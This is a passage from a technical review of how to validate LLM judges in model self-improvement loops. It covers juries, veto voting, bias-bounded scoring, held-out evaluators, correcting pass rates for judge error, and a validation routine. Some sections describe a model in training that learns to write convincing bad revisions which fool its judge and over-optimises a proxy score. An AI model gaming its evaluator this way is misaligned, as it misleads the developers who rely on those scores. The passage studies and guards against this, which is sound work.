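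The jury was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the jury did 6.5 and 2.5 points worse than the best judge. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of those errors may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

Other results support this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* estimates that ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), no median-rating jury reliably beat the most accurate single judge on any of seven sets of ratings.

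*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) is more favourable to juries. Groups of three judges had less bias than one judge when rating sentiment and toxicity, especially if the members also used different prompts and rating scales. These results are compatible with Kohli's because they compare juries with the average judge, not the best one. Developers need labelled examples to identify the best judge, and without them a jury offers some protection against picking a bad one.

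When model judges are too lenient, it helps to let a minority of them reject an item. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught only 19.2%. When four votes were enough to reject an item, the models together caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

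The jury still accepted more than two thirds of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone was stricter, catching 53.5% of the invalid feedback and accepting 83.8% of the valid feedback. About 7.5% of all the feedback was invalid, so roughly 95.7% of what Gemini accepted would be valid, compared with 94.5% for the jury. For a loop that can discard more examples, one judge would have been cheaper and more precise than 14. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find that four was the right number of votes for a veto.

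### Combining word overlap with a judge

ROUGE and a judge make different mistakes, so requiring both to approve a revision can catch errors that one of them would miss. In the tablet example, they disagree about both the dangerous revision and the good paraphrase, so the loop would reject both. This keeps out the dangerous revision, but the model learns nothing about good paraphrases. Ramji and colleagues and Shi and colleagues compared ROUGE with a judge but didn't test the two together, so we can't tell from their results whether the extra safety is worth the lost examples.

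Word overlap is more useful for catching copied text. Wahi's Teacher rejects changes that repeat about ten or more consecutive words from a training case. In STaPLe, a principle can carry the reference's wording into a revision, so a program could apply the same limit to words shared with the reference. This check would miss paraphrased leaks and wrongly flag text that has to quote a source, such as a legal provision.

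Minimum overlap scores are riskier. Wahi's suites required an extract and the reference passage to share at least half of the words that appear in either. If an agent quotes only the 12 words that matter from a 30-word passage, the score is $12/30 = 0.4$ and the extract fails.

### Limiting the effect of a measured bias

Feuer and colleagues developed a method called bias-bounded evaluation, which limits how far a bias can move a judge's scores. Developers first alter answers in ways that shouldn't matter, such as their formatting, and record how much the scores change. Let $f(D)$ be the scores for a fixed batch of answers $D$, and let $D'$ be the same batch with one answer altered at random. The judge's sensitivity is

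$$\Delta = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(D) - f(D')\rVert^2}.$$

The method then pulls every score towards a central value, multiplying its distance from the centre by a factor $\alpha$, and adds a little random noise. The resulting scores $M$ satisfy

$$\Pr\big[\lVert M(D) - M(D')\rVert > \tau\big] \le \delta,$$

so an alteration of this kind moves the scores by more than the tolerance $\tau$ with a probability of at most $\delta$. The guarantee requires $\alpha\Delta\sqrt{2/\delta} < \tau$. If the sensitivity is half a point, $\tau = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$, then $\alpha$ must be below about 0.07. A lead of one point over the draft shrinks to 0.07 points or less.

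The guarantee applies only to that batch and to the biases the developers measured, along with any unknown biases that have no larger effect. Feuer and colleagues measured sensitivity to formatting and how poorly a judge's scores on separate criteria explain its overall score. The second measurement doesn't alter any answers, so it fits the definition less well.

With four older judges on 500 Arena-Hard questions, the adjusted scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the judges' original rankings. This correlation doesn't measure agreement with people. A judge that consistently preferred wrong answers could get the same guarantee and correlation. It is also unclear how strict the guarantee was, because the paper gives the tolerance as 0.5 in some places and 0.05 in another.

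The method would do little for a loop that accepts any revision scoring higher than its draft. Pulling all scores towards the same value leaves their order unchanged, so only the noise could alter a decision. The guarantee holds even without noise, since the proof sets only an upper limit on the noise. The sensitivity measurement is more useful. If reformatting alone often moves a score by half a point, a half-point lead is weak evidence of improvement.

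### An evaluator kept out of selection

Only an evaluator whose results the loop never uses to choose anything can show whether the loop is improving the model, so none of these measures is enough. In Wahi's system, a program splits each large enough test suite once, shows the models only the training cases, and records only the overall pass rate on the held-out cases, so details of the held-out failures can't influence the next change.

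The evaluator also needs enough cases. On Wahi's largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers the match unlikely to be a coincidence, but the held-out gain is only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result of one case.

Keeping test data separate from tuning data matters for the judge as well as the model. After Wahi tuned a judge on 15 code directories, the judge exactly matched the reference ratings on 80% of those directories but on only 51.9% of all 54, which implies about 41% on the other 39. Part of the drop may come from the reference ratings themselves, since people rated the 15 directories and a model rated the other 39.

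Running tests uses most of the compute. In Wahi's largest suite, one cycle used about 45 million tokens for evaluation and 15,000 for diagnosing, drafting and reviewing the change. Adding a second judge model would be cheaper than using human raters, but it may share the first judge's errors, as happened with the judge that Zhou kept out of training. Human raters, or programs that check answers, provide stronger evidence.

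### Correcting a pass rate for known errors

An unreliable judge can still give a usable estimate of average quality if developers know how often it is wrong. Its sensitivity is the share of good answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of bad answers it rejects. If a share $\theta$ of the answers are good, the judge accepts a share

$$p = \text{sensitivity} \cdot \theta + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \theta).$$

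Solving for $\theta$ gives the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 45% of revisions. The true share of good revisions is $(0.45 + 0.7 - 1)/(0.8 + 0.7 - 1) = 0.15/0.5$, or 30%. Out of 100 revisions, the judge accepts 24 of the 30 good ones and 21 of the 70 bad ones.

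With these error rates, the raw pass rate is too high when less than 60% of the revisions are good and too low when more than 60% are. The size of the correction also depends on the raw rate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The correction changed rates near 20% by less than a percentage point, but the same formula would lower a raw rate of 5% to about 2%.

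The correction is useful for tracking progress but not for choosing examples, because it applies to the average and can't identify the 21 bad revisions among the 45 that the judge accepted. If the loop trains on all 45, nearly half of its training data is bad, whatever figure the developers report.

It also requires many human labels. If developers estimate the error rates in this example from 100 good and 100 bad revisions, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 17% to 43%, even with unlimited judge calls. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side would take about 720 of each. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide, but the corrected rate in their example is zero, so the interval can only extend upwards.

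*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that having the judge score more outputs can't remove this uncertainty. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) found 48 labels per group too few for a precise comparison. The problem is worst with weak judges, because the correction then divides by a small number, which magnifies every error. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports this difficulty when sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1.44. The correction can also fail completely, as it did in *Catching One in Five* (2026), where the judge found roughly a fifth of the faults in a production system but flagged none in one batch, leaving nothing to correct.

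The labelled answers must resemble the answers to which the correction is applied. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied error rates from a full test set to easier parts of it, and 30 of 35 corrected accuracies came out above 100%. A loop has the same problem because it keeps the revisions its judge scores highest, including many that were wrongly scored highly. Error rates from randomly chosen revisions therefore don't apply to the kept ones.

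### Why training makes the error rates out of date

Suppose the model in the 45% example learns to write more convincing bad revisions, and the judge's specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The true rate is still 30%, but out of 100 revisions the judge now accepts 24 good ones and 35 bad ones, or 59%. Correcting this with the old specificity gives $(0.59 - 0.3)/0.5 = 58\%$. The raw pass rate rises by 14 points and the corrected rate by 28, although the true rate has not changed.

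Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found a similar effect in 20 pairs of coding-agent versions, using software tests to establish which solutions worked. The judges' raw verdicts misstated the difference between two versions by 3.8 points. Correcting the verdicts with the judges' error rates on the older version raised the error to 19.5 points. The judges also accepted more failed solutions from the more capable agents. Regularly checking a judge on a fixed set of old labelled answers can't reveal this.

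Using one set of judge error rates for two models can reverse a comparison between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example with biology questions. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 measures how well a judge tells good answers from bad, and is zero for a judge that can't. For the judge Mistral Large, it was 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler recommends measuring this value separately for each model and reporting its uncertainty before trusting a corrected comparison.

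A judge's error rates sometimes carry over from one model to another. Jain and colleagues used labelled feedback from five models to correct their judges' estimates for another model, and the corrected estimates were off by at most 1.2 points. But none of those models had trained against the judges, so developers should measure the rates again after each round of a self-improvement loop.

### A validation routine for a new loop

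Before the first round, people should compare a sample of drafts with their revisions, as they do when setting the threshold. The same labels give a first estimate of the judge's error rates. Developers should then add revisions they have deliberately made worse and count how many the test accepts.

| Change to a good draft | Weakness if the test accepts it |
|---|---|
| Reverse a fact, such as "with food" to "without food" | Misses errors of meaning |
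| Change one name or figure | Misses small factual errors |
| Delete a necessary sentence | Favours brevity |
| Add a paragraph of filler | Favours length |
| Add headings and self-praise | Favours polish |

About 60 examples of each kind of change are enough for a rough check. If the test accepts none of the 60, its true acceptance rate for that kind is probably below 5%. Planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own, so passing this check is only a minimum requirement.

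Next, people should compare a random sample of accepted revisions and a random sample of rejected ones with their drafts, without seeing the test's decisions. For the lenient test, which passes 80% of better revisions and 30% of the others, they should find that about 53 of 100 accepted revisions improve on their drafts, compared with 11 of 100 rejected ones. If the two numbers are close, the test is little better than random selection, which checking only the accepted revisions would not reveal.

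In every round, developers should record the average proxy score and have people compare the new model's answers with the previous model's on held-out prompts. If the proxy score rises but held-out quality doesn't, the loop may be over-optimising the proxy. Wahi's system raises a similar warning when the pass rate improves on the training cases but not on the held-out ones. However, it stops only after three iterations without improvement on the training cases. An over-optimising loop might never meet that condition, because its proxy score keeps rising.

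The stopping rule should therefore depend on held-out quality, with some allowance for noise. Suppose quality really rises by 3 points per round and the standard error of the measured change is 4 points. About 23% of rounds will show no measured gain, so stopping at the first such round would end many good runs early. The probability of two such rounds in a row is about 5% or less.

A reasonable rule is to pause at the first warning and collect more human comparisons, then stop if those comparisons also show no gain or if the next round produces another warning. Developers can return to the model saved from the last round in which held-out quality rose and measure its improvement on new prompts.
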